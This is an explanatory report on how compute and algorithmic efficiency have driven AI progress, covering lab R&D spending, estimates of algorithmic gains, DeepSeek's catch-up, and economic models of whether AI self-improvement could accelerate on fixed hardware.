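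The largest training runs have not always produced the best models. In the two and a half years after GPT-4's release, Epoch AI found, most of the leading models used less than three times its training compute. Growth of fivefold a year would have meant a factor of about 56. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more but did not clearly beat its rivals. Grok 4 did not seem markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4 either, and some observers suspect that xAI lacked its competitors' algorithmic improvements, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

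### How laboratories divide their compute

A final training run produces the released model. Before it, a company tests ideas on smaller models, generates artificial training data and trains models it never releases. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compared three companies' total spending on research and development (R&D) compute with the estimated cost of their final runs.

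| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | Late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The totals for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese companies, come from documents they published when they went public. OpenAI's come from press reports of figures it showed investors, which included projections for the last months of 2024. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of a final run by dividing its FLOP by the rate at which a chip does useful work, then multiplying the resulting chip-hours by an hourly rent of $1.50 to $3. The results are uncertain. MiniMax's share falls to about 12% if its Hailuo video models are excluded, although that calculation leaves Hailuo's research costs in the total.

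These shares measure spending. The share of FLOP that went to experiments was probably smaller, since chips stand idle more often during experiments. This happens because researchers wait between runs, fix errors and restart failed jobs.

Serving customers takes much of the remaining compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $1.8 billion on inference in 2024, roughly a quarter of its compute spending. In 2025 OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between R&D and inference, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates that at most 27% of Anthropic's $8.95 billion compute bill in the first half of 2026 went to serving paying customers, while at least 66% went to training, research and the company's own use of Claude.

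Anthropic made this choice even though its customers wanted more compute than it could supply. A company that gives up sales to run experiments must expect those experiments to be valuable, which supports the claim that finding better algorithms takes compute as well as ideas. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, said on a podcast quoted by Transformer that developers want to be sure of the algorithm before they commit to an expensive run.

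The spending does not show how much slower research would be with less compute. Researchers who have plenty of chips may run experiments they could have replaced with more thought. Once someone has found a method, others can copy it for much less. Denain and Wu expected companies behind the leaders to need fewer experiments and spend a larger share on final training runs. MiniMax fits this prediction but Z.ai does not, and three companies are too few to settle it.

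### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

Before GPT-5, OpenAI used about 100 times as much training compute for each whole-numbered generation of GPT as for the last. It probably used less for GPT-5, released in August 2025, than for GPT-4.5, released that February, yet GPT-5 did better at many useful tasks, including coding and search. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. Running 60,000 chips for 120 days at 35% of their peak speed would take about 2 × 10^26 FLOP, ten times the estimate for GPT-4.

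Epoch AI attributes the reversal to post-training. OpenAI could get more from extra reinforcement learning on a smaller model than from more pre-training. Applying the same methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken more experiments, specially prepared problems and time, while competitors such as Anthropic were ahead in coding. This is Epoch AI's reconstruction from outside OpenAI.

The comparison shows that the model with the larger training run is not always the better one. It is weaker evidence against the broader view that computing power sets the pace, because OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 when experiments are counted along with the training run. The company's spending on R&D compute was on course to reach about $9 billion in 2025, up from $5 billion. Developers can also use a large model to write training material for a smaller one, and it is unclear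 whether the smaller model's total should then include the compute used to train the larger one.

Epoch AI expected the saving to be temporary. By one estimate, developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. If it started at 1% of pre-training compute, it would reach the same level in eight months, and any further large increase would then require a larger total budget. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would use more training compute than GPT-4.5. This prediction is hard to check because Epoch AI has little data on closed models released after early 2025.

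### Separating compute from algorithms

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) states that growth in compute has driven much of AI's progress so far. The exact share can't be calculated from the historical record, because compute, research staff and algorithms all grew together and helped each other grow. More compute let researchers test more ideas, which led to better models. Those models brought in revenue and investment, which companies spent on more compute. A chart of AI ability against compute would look much the same if better algorithms had caused most of the progress.

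If the view covers all the compute a company uses, including compute for experiments, it also becomes hard to refute. The leading companies have had more compute every year, so any improvement in their models is consistent with the view. A better test would be a period in which compute grew slowly while research continued.

Growth in AI companies' compute may slow within a few years. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic used about 15–20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, and their compute has been growing faster than the world total. If they started at 20% and quadrupled their compute every year while the world's tripled, they would be using about 80% of it within five years. Their compute could then grow only as fast as chip production, and continuing to quadruple it would require annual investment in AI hardware, already close to $1 trillion, to more than double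 every year. Epoch AI does not expect progress to stop then, because chips would keep improving and companies could still do research with the compute they had. If AI abilities kept improving at their old rate after compute growth slowed, computing power would no longer be the "pacing factor" that Moravec described.

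## How much of AI's progress has come from better algorithms

Researchers separate algorithmic progress from growth in compute by comparing how much training compute it took to reach the same level of performance in different years. If reaching a given test score took 9 × 10^23 FLOP in one year and 3 × 10^23 in the next, algorithmic efficiency tripled. Faster chips do not affect the result, because the method counts operations instead of hours or dollars. Better training data does affect it, so "algorithmic progress" in these studies usually covers every improvement except more compute.

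Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year. Suppose a company's largest training run takes 10^25 FLOP in the base year, its training compute then grows fivefold a year, the recent rate for leading models, and its algorithmic efficiency triples every year. Two years later, its largest run takes 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP and its methods are nine times as efficient, so its effective compute is 2.25 × 10^27 FLOP. That is 225 times the starting amount, with a factor of 25 from compute and 9 from algorithms. Because the factors multiply, each one's share of the growth is its logarithm divided by the logarithm of the total. The share from algorithms is therefore ln 9 ÷ ln 225, or 41%. If efficiency grew tenfold a year instead, that share would be 59%.

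### Linear programming and chess

The most quoted comparison comes from linear programming, a method outside AI for finding the best plan within given limits, such as the most profitable mix of products for a factory with limited materials and machine time. The mathematician Martin Grötschel noted that one production-planning model would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003. *Big Problems With Big Iron* (2011) traces the example to *Designing a Digital Future*, a 2010 report by the US president's science advisers. Faster processors contributed a factor of roughly 1,000 and better algorithms a factor of roughly 43,000, for a total speedup of 43 million. Over the 15 years, that averages to a factor of 1.58 a year for hardware and 2.04 for algorithms.

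Gains on one planning model don't show how much algorithms have improved in general. *Algorithms vs Moore's Law* (2015) quotes a second figure from the same report, a 30,000-fold gain between 1991 and 2008 in mixed integer programming, where some of the quantities must be whole numbers. But this field is closely related to the planning model's, and many of the gains in both came from the same improvements in linear algebra.

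Wider surveys suggest more modest gains from algorithms. Katja Grace compared six fields in 2013, including chess, factoring large numbers and machine learning, and estimated that gains from algorithms had been 50–100% as large as those from hardware. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve* (2021) counted improvements across many families of algorithms. In the 1970s researchers discovered 23 new families and improved 34% of the existing ones, but both rates fell in later decades. This may be because some algorithms had already reached their theoretical best, or because researchers had used up the easy ideas.

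Chess allows a more direct test, because a new program can be run at the speed of an old machine. In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke (2020) simulated 10,000 matches between Stockfish 8, a strong modern program, and slowed-down copies of it, with older programs for calibration. Stockfish 8 reached Kasparov's level at 68 MIPS, a speed available from an ordinary desktop processor in 1994. IBM's Deep Blue had 480 special chess chips when it beat him in 1997. Hippke estimated the advantage of modern software at two to three orders of magnitude of compute, or about ten years of hardware progress. The advantage shrank on still older computers, which can do very little with any program.

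Testing old software on new hardware is harder than the reverse. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), Hippke set an old program called Rebel 6 against Stockfish on a modern machine. Stockfish won all 1,000 games, so the gap could not be measured. Comparing the 2013 and 2021 versions of Stockfish worked better. The older version needed about 32 times as much compute to match the newer one, while good desktop processors had become about eight times as fast. Software therefore accounted for five of the eight doublings in effective compute, and hardware for the other three. Hippke attributed 50–70% of the improvement in rating points to algorithms, although the games lasted only about 30 seconds.

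Some of that software might be better only on fast computers. *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* proposes running old and new programs on both old and new machines. If the new program's advantage is larger on the new machine, part of the progress came from adapting to better hardware.

### Estimates for neural networks

The first well-known measurement of algorithmic progress in neural networks used AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, as its baseline. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, reimplemented 15 later models and found that by 2019 developers could match AlexNet's performance with 44 times less training compute, which means efficiency had doubled about every 16 months. Such estimates depend on the performance target, as Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out. Early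 networks can reach an easy target with a little more compute, so algorithms seem to matter less. They might need an enormous amount to reach a hard target, so nearly all the progress seems to come from algorithms.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) fitted a statistical model to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. It estimated that the pre-training compute needed to reach a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). That is a gain of about 2.7-fold a year, usually rounded to three. A later calculation with updated data widened the interval to between 1.5-fold and 64-fold a year.

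Language models soon score near the top of any single test, which makes it difficult to compare them over many years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) places models and benchmarks on one scale of ability and difficulty. Two models that were never given the same test can then be compared through other models and tests that overlap with both. The paper's main estimate is a sixfold gain a year from better algorithms, with a range of 2 to 50 times across families of models. Two other ways of analysing the data gave tenfold and twentyfold gains.

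The highest of the well-known estimates comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) fits a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached a given ability with the least compute at the time, and finds gains of 16- to 60-fold a year.

| Study | Systems | Gain per year | Range |
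|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 1.7× | – |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Language models, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.5–64× |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Language models, many benchmarks | 6× | 2–50× |
| MIRI | Language models, 2023–2025 | 16–60× | 2–200× around an overall guess of 20× |

The ranges are wide because few models have both a known training compute and a comparable test score. A trend line fitted to only a handful of models can give absurd results. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating that fivefold monthly gain in efficiency over a year would give a gain of 5^12, or about 244 million times.

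Statistical models have a different weakness. The 2024 study assumed that every laboratory had equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill objected that this assumption can make progress look much faster or slower than it was, because laboratories with more compute may also have better methods. The true growth rate could be as little as a ninth of the estimate.

Comparing a single pair of models avoids some of these problems. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, took about as much training compute as GPT-3 from 2020 but does far better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Turning that difference into a rate requires an estimate of how much more compute the older methods would have needed to reach the same score. Epoch AI puts the gain at two- to fivefold a year, which compounds over five years to between 32-fold and more than 3,000-fold. The best guess in the same analysis for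 all training, including post-training, is tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50.

### Catching up and advancing the frontier

Part of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Catch-up progress is the reduction in compute needed to match an earlier model's performance. Frontier progress is the increase in the best achievable performance due to better methods. A company might match last year's best model with a sixteenth of the compute, but applying the same methods to its largest model might improve it much less than sixteen times as much compute would.

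Distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, can make gains in efficiency look larger than they are. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the abilities of Google's BERT model with 3% of its training compute. This looks like a 33-fold gain in efficiency on a chart of compute against ability because the chart leaves out the compute used to train BERT. Developers cannot use distillation this way to match a model that does not exist yet.

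*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compares 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using their training compute and their scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU benchmark. It uses a regression to estimate how much of the difference in scores came from each of four sources: compute, progress shared by the whole field, each company's methods, and a remainder specific to each model.

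Between early 2023 and late 2024, shared progress cut the compute needed for a given score 7.5-fold, or about 3.5-fold a year. The smallest model from a major developer that could score 15%, after correcting for guesses, needed 50 times less compute at the end of that period than at the start. With small developers included, the drop was about 8,000-fold. Over roughly two years, these drops work out to about 7-fold and 90-fold a year, so changing which models are counted can move an estimate from one end of the published range to the other.

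At the frontier, compute mattered much more. It accounted for 77% of the performance of Llama 2 70B, the best model in the first part of the period, and 88% for GPT-4.5, the best in the last part. The growth in compute could explain the whole improvement between them. Mertens and colleagues estimate that compute grew nearly 5,000-fold, which seems too high for these two models. Llama 2 took about 8 × 10^23 FLOP by the standard formula, and GPT-4.5 took an estimated 2 × 10^26, only about 240 times as much. But even a 240-fold increase is far larger than the 7.5-fold gain from shared progress.

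Their data also stop before GPT-5 and most reasoning models, so they cover a period when companies mainly scaled up pre-training. GPT-4.5 is also an unusual end point, because GPT-5 soon outperformed it on many tasks, probably with a smaller training run.

Falling prices are an even less reliable guide to frontier progress. The price of a given level of ability has fallen 9- to 900-fold a year, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, but this includes cheaper hardware and changes in what companies charge. Developers also train small models for much longer than usual to make them cheaper to run. Cutting inference compute tenfold this way takes 10 to 100 times more training compute, so the price falls while training becomes less efficient.

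Catch-up rates can also understate progress. Hernandez and Brown thought their figure of 44 might greatly understate progress in image recognition, because efficiency on a task may rise fastest before anyone can do the task at all. The methods of an earlier decade might have needed an astronomical amount of compute to match AlexNet, and a measurement that starts with AlexNet leaves out the progress that made it possible.

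### Data and model design

GPT-2, released in 2019, and DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years later, are both transformers, the network design behind nearly all current language models. If efficiency had grown tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, but the design changes between them look too small to explain such a gain. Beren Millidge argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that most of the measured gain came from better training data instead. Developers used to train on loosely selected web pages, but they now filter the text heavily and add artificial examples aimed at the tasks they care about.

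Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared the gains from better data with the gains from better training recipes (model design and training method). They took one published recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on different combinations, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. With 10^19 FLOP per model, updating the data from 2019 to 2025 gave a 12-fold gain in efficiency, and updating the recipe gave a 3.7-fold gain.

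The two gains overlap. Multiplying them gives about 44-fold, but changing from the 2019 recipe and data to those of 2025 yielded only about 15-fold over six years, or 1.57-fold a year. The usual estimate is much higher, at threefold a year, which would give 729-fold over the same period.

Patel and Han warned against concluding that work on model design was unimportant. Much of that work went into making large training runs possible, for example by keeping the numbers inside a network from growing out of control. Experiments with small models barely show the benefit of such improvements. Careful selection of training text may also matter less for a large model, which has more capacity to learn from text of mixed quality. Most of the datasets they tested come from the same archive of web pages, so the improvement from better selection has a limit.

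### Gains that appear only at large scale

The calculation of effective compute assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found evidence against this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They first tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023 that the 2024 study implies. They took a small modern transformer, replaced one component at a time with its older equivalent, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss.

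Most changes gave less than a twofold gain. All the tested improvements together, including the switch from the older LSTM design to the transformer, made training 7.9 times as efficient at this small scale. Multiplying the individual gains would have given 21.7, so these improvements overlap too. Including published estimates for untested changes brought the total to about 76, roughly 1/290 of 22,000.

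They then trained LSTMs and transformers of different sizes. An LSTM reads a text one word at a time and updates a running memory, while a transformer can process all the words of a training text at once. The transformer's loss fell faster as compute increased, so its advantage grew with scale.

Suppose, using invented exponents, that the part of the loss that training can remove is proportional to C^−0.06 for an old method and C^−0.09 for a new one, where C is the amount of compute, and that both perform equally well with one unit. With 100 units, the new method reaches a loss that the old one needs 100^1.5 = 1,000 units to reach, so it is 10 times as efficient. With 10,000 units, it is 100 times as efficient. If the largest models grew from 100 to 10,000 units, someone who measured efficiency at the scale of each year's largest models would record a tenfold gain, even though nobody had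 improved the algorithm.

Gundlach and colleagues extended their measured curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023. At that scale, they estimated a total gain of about 3,360-fold over the LSTM.

| Change | Gain at 2023 scale | Does it grow with scale? |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTM to early transformer | 352× | Yes |
| Chinchilla's balance between model size and data | 3.7× | Yes |
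| All other changes they included | 2.6× | Little or not at all |

On a logarithmic scale, the first two changes make up 88% of the total. At 10^16 FLOP, the gain over the same period might be only about 20-fold. This is less than the 32-fold improvement Moore's law would bring in a decade, so hardware may have improved faster than algorithms for someone with a small computer.

This finding also means that the measured rate of progress depends on which older model is used for comparison. If developers keep using the same kind of transformer and only make it larger, its advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year. Its advantage over a slightly older transformer stays at about twofold, so the rate of progress by that comparison is zero.

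*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an extreme example of how growth in compute can be mistaken for algorithmic progress. Economists usually estimate algorithmic progress by assuming that capability equals A × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the training compute, and then dividing capability by T. Suppose capability is instead min(A, T) × T, so that better algorithms help only until A reaches T. With A = 1,000 and T = 100, capability is 10,000, and improving A tenfold changes nothing. Raising T to 1,000 increases capability to 1,000,000. Economists using the usual method would conclude that algorithms had improved tenfold, even though only the compute had changed.

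The evidence for dependence on scale is suggestive but not conclusive. Gundlach and colleagues trained their LSTMs with less than 10^17 FLOP, so their estimate for 2023 extrapolates the curve by about five orders of magnitude. A small error in the slope would greatly change the result, and more careful tuning might have improved the LSTMs' performance. The 2024 study also tested whether the slopes had changed over time and found the effect negligible. But compute rose over time in its data, so such a fit may not reliably distinguish a steeper curve from a steady gain.

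In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two kinds of improvement by comparing models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Multi-query attention and sparse attention, which save memory or computation when a model handles long texts, reduced the smaller model's efficiency to 0.67 and 0.52 times that of the unchanged version. In the larger model they were almost neutral, at 0.93 and 0.96. This fits the idea that some methods help only at scale, although neither model was large enough to show a benefit.

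Sanderson and colleagues classed three other techniques as independent of compute because they helped in both models. Together they made training 3.5 times as efficient in the smaller model but only 1.8 times in the larger one. The difference could be chance, since they tested only two sizes with short training runs, but it suggests that a gain found on a small model may shrink, as well as grow, in a larger one.

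### How much compute the discoveries took

A method that works best at large scale might still take little compute to discover. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 improvements used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and adds up the compute used in the experiments that introduced each one. About half would have been possible with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, or with no more than eight H100 chips. Nine used a negligible amount of compute, mostly because they do the same calculation faster, which can be shown without a full training run.

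The transformer is the most important recent algorithm, and training all the models in its original paper took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP. LineShine could do that much computation in under four seconds at its 16-bit peak. ASCI White, the fastest computer of 2000, could have done the same arithmetic in about 94 days at its November 2000 speed, if it had enough memory and a suitable program.

But researchers in 2000 would have needed much more than those experiments. Barnett's figures omit failed attempts, the earlier research each improvement built on, and later tests at larger scale. Gundlach and colleagues point out that larger tests can be essential, because a small test may make an important method look ordinary. The reported compute requirements are also rising by a factor of 2.5 a year, much faster than the price of computing falls. If that continues, the typical improvement that needs training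 runs will take about 10^24 FLOP by 2028.

One comment on *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* objects more broadly that running new software on an old computer shows that the old computer was fast enough, but not that anyone could have written the software without faster ones. This objection also applies to the chess tests. It is plausible, but nobody can rerun history with slower computers to test it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that new algorithms may also have depended on faster computers because of researchers' choices. Researchers knew that compute was growing and may have looked for methods that suit large scale, when they could have found others that suit small scale.

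### Laboratories with less hardware

If compute is essential, laboratories with less of it should stay far behind. How far depends on the catch-up rate. A laboratory with a tenth of the leader's compute can match a given model once efficiency has improved tenfold. This takes about 25 months if efficiency improves threefold a year, and seven to ten months at MIRI's rates of 16- to 60-fold a year.

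DeepSeek, which develops its models under American restrictions on chip exports, came close to the performance of OpenAI's o1 within a few months, using less training compute. Over four months, algorithmic progress of threefold a year would make up for only a 1.4-fold difference in compute, and even 60-fold a year would make up for only about a fourfold difference. A larger gap would need another explanation, such as DeepSeek being more efficient than its competitors, or learning from their published ideas or their models' outputs (distillation). Epoch AI thinks heavy use of distillation would make the rapid catch-up less mysterious, but that it does not account for all of the progress of Chinese models.

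DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B allow a more exact comparison. Training DeepSeek-V3 took 2.788 million hours of chip time on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 made for export to China. Sanderson and colleagues report that Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million hours on H100s and performed about as well or worse. Llama therefore used about eleven times as many chip hours, and on better chips.

Some observers doubt DeepSeek's figure. Even if it is accurate, it covers only the final training run, which tends to use a small part of a company's research compute. The comparison also depends on the rival chosen. In the regression by Mertens and colleagues, DeepSeek's models were 2.3 times as efficient as those of small developers, while Microsoft's were about 60 times as efficient. Microsoft has plenty of compute, but its Phi models are small and were trained largely on artificial text, so some compute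 may go uncounted, as with distillation.

Laboratories that release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also share their methods. Barnett traced 17 improvements in DeepSeek-V3 and found that only 5 came from DeepSeek. He thinks even that share is too high, because companies tend to cite their own work. The rest came from researchers elsewhere, some with far more hardware. Barnett concluded that export controls on chips are unlikely to slow the discovery of new algorithms in rival countries, because those countries probably already have enough hardware for current methods. But his evidence comes from a period when they could also read the results of experiments done elsewhere.

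DeepSeek's chief executive has said that the company's problem was restrictions on advanced chips, never money. He has an interest in seeing the restrictions lifted, but his statement fits the finding that better methods help most when a developer can also use them at large scale. A cleaner test of what algorithms can do alone would need a capable lab with a fixed stock of chips and no access to its competitors' papers or models.

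## Whether self-improvement could run on a fixed stock of hardware

Economists and AI researchers have tried to calculate what would happen if AI systems took over the work of AI researchers while the number of chips stayed the same. If progress then kept speeding up, the result would be a software intelligence explosion, and existing hardware would be enough in the most demanding sense, which is to keep a system improving itself. Nobody has tested this by holding a leading AI laboratory's stock of chips fixed and measuring how far better software alone would take it.

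### The basic model

Suppose a laboratory has a fixed amount of hardware, H, and AI systems do all of its research. Let A be the amount of useful work its software gets out of each FLOP. If A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so the research effort per month is proportional to A × H. The additional research then improves the software further.

Meanwhile, ideas get harder to find. Let E be all the research done so far, and let r be the number of times A doubles when E doubles. If both start at 1, then A = E^r. Each month adds A × H to E, and A grows r times as fast as E in percentage terms, so:

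growth rate of A = r × (A × H) ÷ E = r × H × E^(r−1)

Because E can only increase, the growth rate rises if r is above 1, stays constant if r is 1, and falls if r is below 1. Extra hardware makes everything happen sooner, but it does not change whether growth speeds up.

Comparing one doubling of A with the next gives the same result. Each doubling requires 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before, but twice as many AI researchers are available to do it. With r = 1.25, the research required rises 1.74-fold and the workforce twofold, so each doubling takes 87% as long as the last. With r = 0.8, the research required rises 2.38-fold and each doubling takes 19% longer than the last. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the later ones take the times shown below.

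| r | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | Time for ten doublings (1,024-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 14.3 months | 24 months | 24.6 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.25 | 10.4 months | 6.9 months | 5.8 years |
| 2 | 8.5 months | 3 months | 3.3 years |

Even with r = 0.8, when progress slows over time, software improves a thousandfold within 25 years. If handing research over to AI also multiplied the laboratory's research effort by ten at the start, every time in the table would be a tenth as long, and the thousandfold improvement would take two and a half years.

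With r = 1.25, the doubling times never add up to more than 7.7 years, however many doublings there are, so A becomes infinite at that point in the model. Real software cannot become infinitely efficient. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) describes a 1960 model that fitted the same kind of curve to the world's population and predicted an infinite population by 2026. The curve described past growth well, but birth rates later fell.

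Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025), therefore include a limit on how efficient software can get. Their result depends on that limit, on r, and on how much research speeds up when AI first takes it over. They estimate about a 60% chance that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into that time.

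### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r using data from years when people did the research. If software efficiency and research effort both grew steadily, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, the economist Karthik Tadepalli uses growth of about 2.5-fold a year for efficiency and about 2.4-fold for research staff. Dividing the logarithms (0.92 ÷ 0.86) gives r = 1.07.

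Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson made the best-known case that r could be above 1 in a 2025 report for Forethought, an organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. They compared how quickly software efficiency doubled in several areas with how quickly research inputs grew, and estimated r at 1 to 4. Ege Erdil and colleagues had found a lower value for computer chess in 2024. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), published by Epoch AI, added estimates for language models and computer vision.

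| Source | Central estimate of r | Range | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | – | 1–4 | Several areas of software |
| Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Computer chess |
| Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | Computer vision |
| Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | Computer vision |
| Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Language models |
| Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | Mostly the cost of running language models |

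Most of the central values are above 1, but four of the six ranges extend below 1. Wide disagreement among published figures for algorithmic progress also weakens all the estimates. Researchers have defended efficiency gains of 1.5-fold, threefold and tenfold a year. If research effort triples every year, those rates imply r values of 0.37, 1 and 2.1 respectively.

It is also unclear which gains would continue without more hardware. Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the measured progress came from changes whose benefit grows with scale. The changes that help equally at every scale made training only about 2.6 times as efficient over 11 years. Dividing that growth by Tadepalli's figure for staff gives r = 0.1, which is probably too low for a laboratory that already has a huge number of chips. If such a laboratory discovered a design that improved on the transformer as much as the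 transformer improved on the LSTM, it would get the full benefit at its present scale.

A more serious problem is that dividing by the growth in staff treats people as the only research input, although laboratories were also getting many more chips for experiments. Suppose efficiency triples in a year while staff grow 2.3-fold and compute for experiments grows 3.3-fold. Counting only staff gives r = 1.32. If staff and compute contribute equally, total research effort grows about 2.75-fold and r falls to 1.08. On a fixed stock of hardware, only the staff half can grow, which halves the effective return to 0.54. The same history is therefore consistent with either an explosion or a slowdown, depending on how much of past progress came from experiments.

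### Adding compute for experiments

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls the need for compute-heavy experiments one of the strongest objections to a software intelligence explosion. Even if a million AI researchers produced excellent ideas, they might have to wait for chips to test them.

How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily one input can replace another. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute, a firm that keeps its costs down raises its ratio of compute to researchers by σ per cent. Economists often use a formula in which σ is constant. With equal weights on the two inputs, it is:

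F = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here K is compute for experiments, L is research labour by humans or AI, and F is the resulting research effort. All three equal 1 at the start. If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1 and the formula becomes F = 2 ÷ (1/K + 1/L). If K stays at 1 while L grows without limit, 1/L approaches 0 and F approaches 2, so adding labour alone can at most double research effort. For any σ below 1, the cap is 2^(σ/(1−σ)) times the starting effort.

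| σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8× | 2.0× | 2× |
| 0.83 (exactly 5/6) | 2.8× | 10× | 32× |
| 1 | 3.2× | 32× | No limit |
| 2.58 | 4.6× | 330× | No limit |

A cap on research effort rules out a lasting acceleration unless each discovery makes the next proportional improvement easier to find. In that case, human researchers alone could have set off an explosion. Whitfill and Wu (2025) consider this fairly implausible in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* If σ is exactly 1, there is no cap, but with equal weights r has to exceed 2 instead of 1. If σ is above 1, the original condition, r > 1, applies.

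The level of the cap on research effort still affects how long improvement takes. With r = 1.25, a 1,024-fold improvement takes 256 times as much research as had been done at the start. In the basic model, this takes 5.8 years because research effort keeps rising. If effort could never exceed 32 times its starting level, it would take at least 15 years, and with a cap of twice the starting level, it would take almost 250 years.

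The equal weights are an assumption. If compute has a tenth of the weight and σ is 0.5, the cap rises from 2 to 10. If a laboratory had all of today's chips but only one researcher, setting L = 1 for that researcher and weighting both inputs equally would imply that hiring thousands more could at most double progress, which is hard to believe. The cap is low only if laboratories already have plenty of researchers for the chips they own.

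### What laboratories' spending suggests

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure σ from AI companies' spending. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, covering staff numbers, wages, the rental price of chips and estimates of compute. Over that period, the price of compute fell sharply relative to wages. If the companies responded by shifting heavily towards compute, then compute and labour are good substitutes.

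In their first calculation, Whitfill and Wu measured research compute in FLOP and found σ = 2.58. At that value, compute and labour would substitute for each other easily, and a shortage of chips would not prevent an intelligence explosion.

The second version counts experiments nearly as large as the company's largest models, so each experiment needs more compute as the models grow. The resulting estimate of σ was −0.10. Negative values are impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

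An example with invented numbers shows how the same spending can give such different values of σ. Suppose wages and staff numbers stay the same, compute becomes ten times cheaper, the largest model grows 100-fold, and the laboratory buys 100 times as much research compute. Measured in FLOP, the price fell tenfold and use rose 100-fold, so σ is 2. But a full-size experiment now costs ten times as much, and the laboratory still runs the same number. Measured in experiments, σ is 0, because the higher price did not lead the laboratory to replace any experiments with researchers.

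Random error does not explain the gap. Moving each estimate two standard errors towards the other, using the larger of the two published errors, still leaves the first at about 1.3 and the second at about 0.7. The answer depends on whether researchers need a certain amount of compute or a certain number of near-full-size tests.

The data are too weak to decide between the two. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI later estimated that only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute went to final training runs that year, which suggests a very different ratio. The error would not matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but if it changed over time, both estimates could be wrong. The second is especially vulnerable because assuming a constant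 ratio implies that every company could always run the same number of full-size experiments, so the number of experiments will almost inevitably seem unresponsive to price.

The first version has better data, but taking the size of the largest models into account completely changed its result. The result should not have changed if this version described research correctly.

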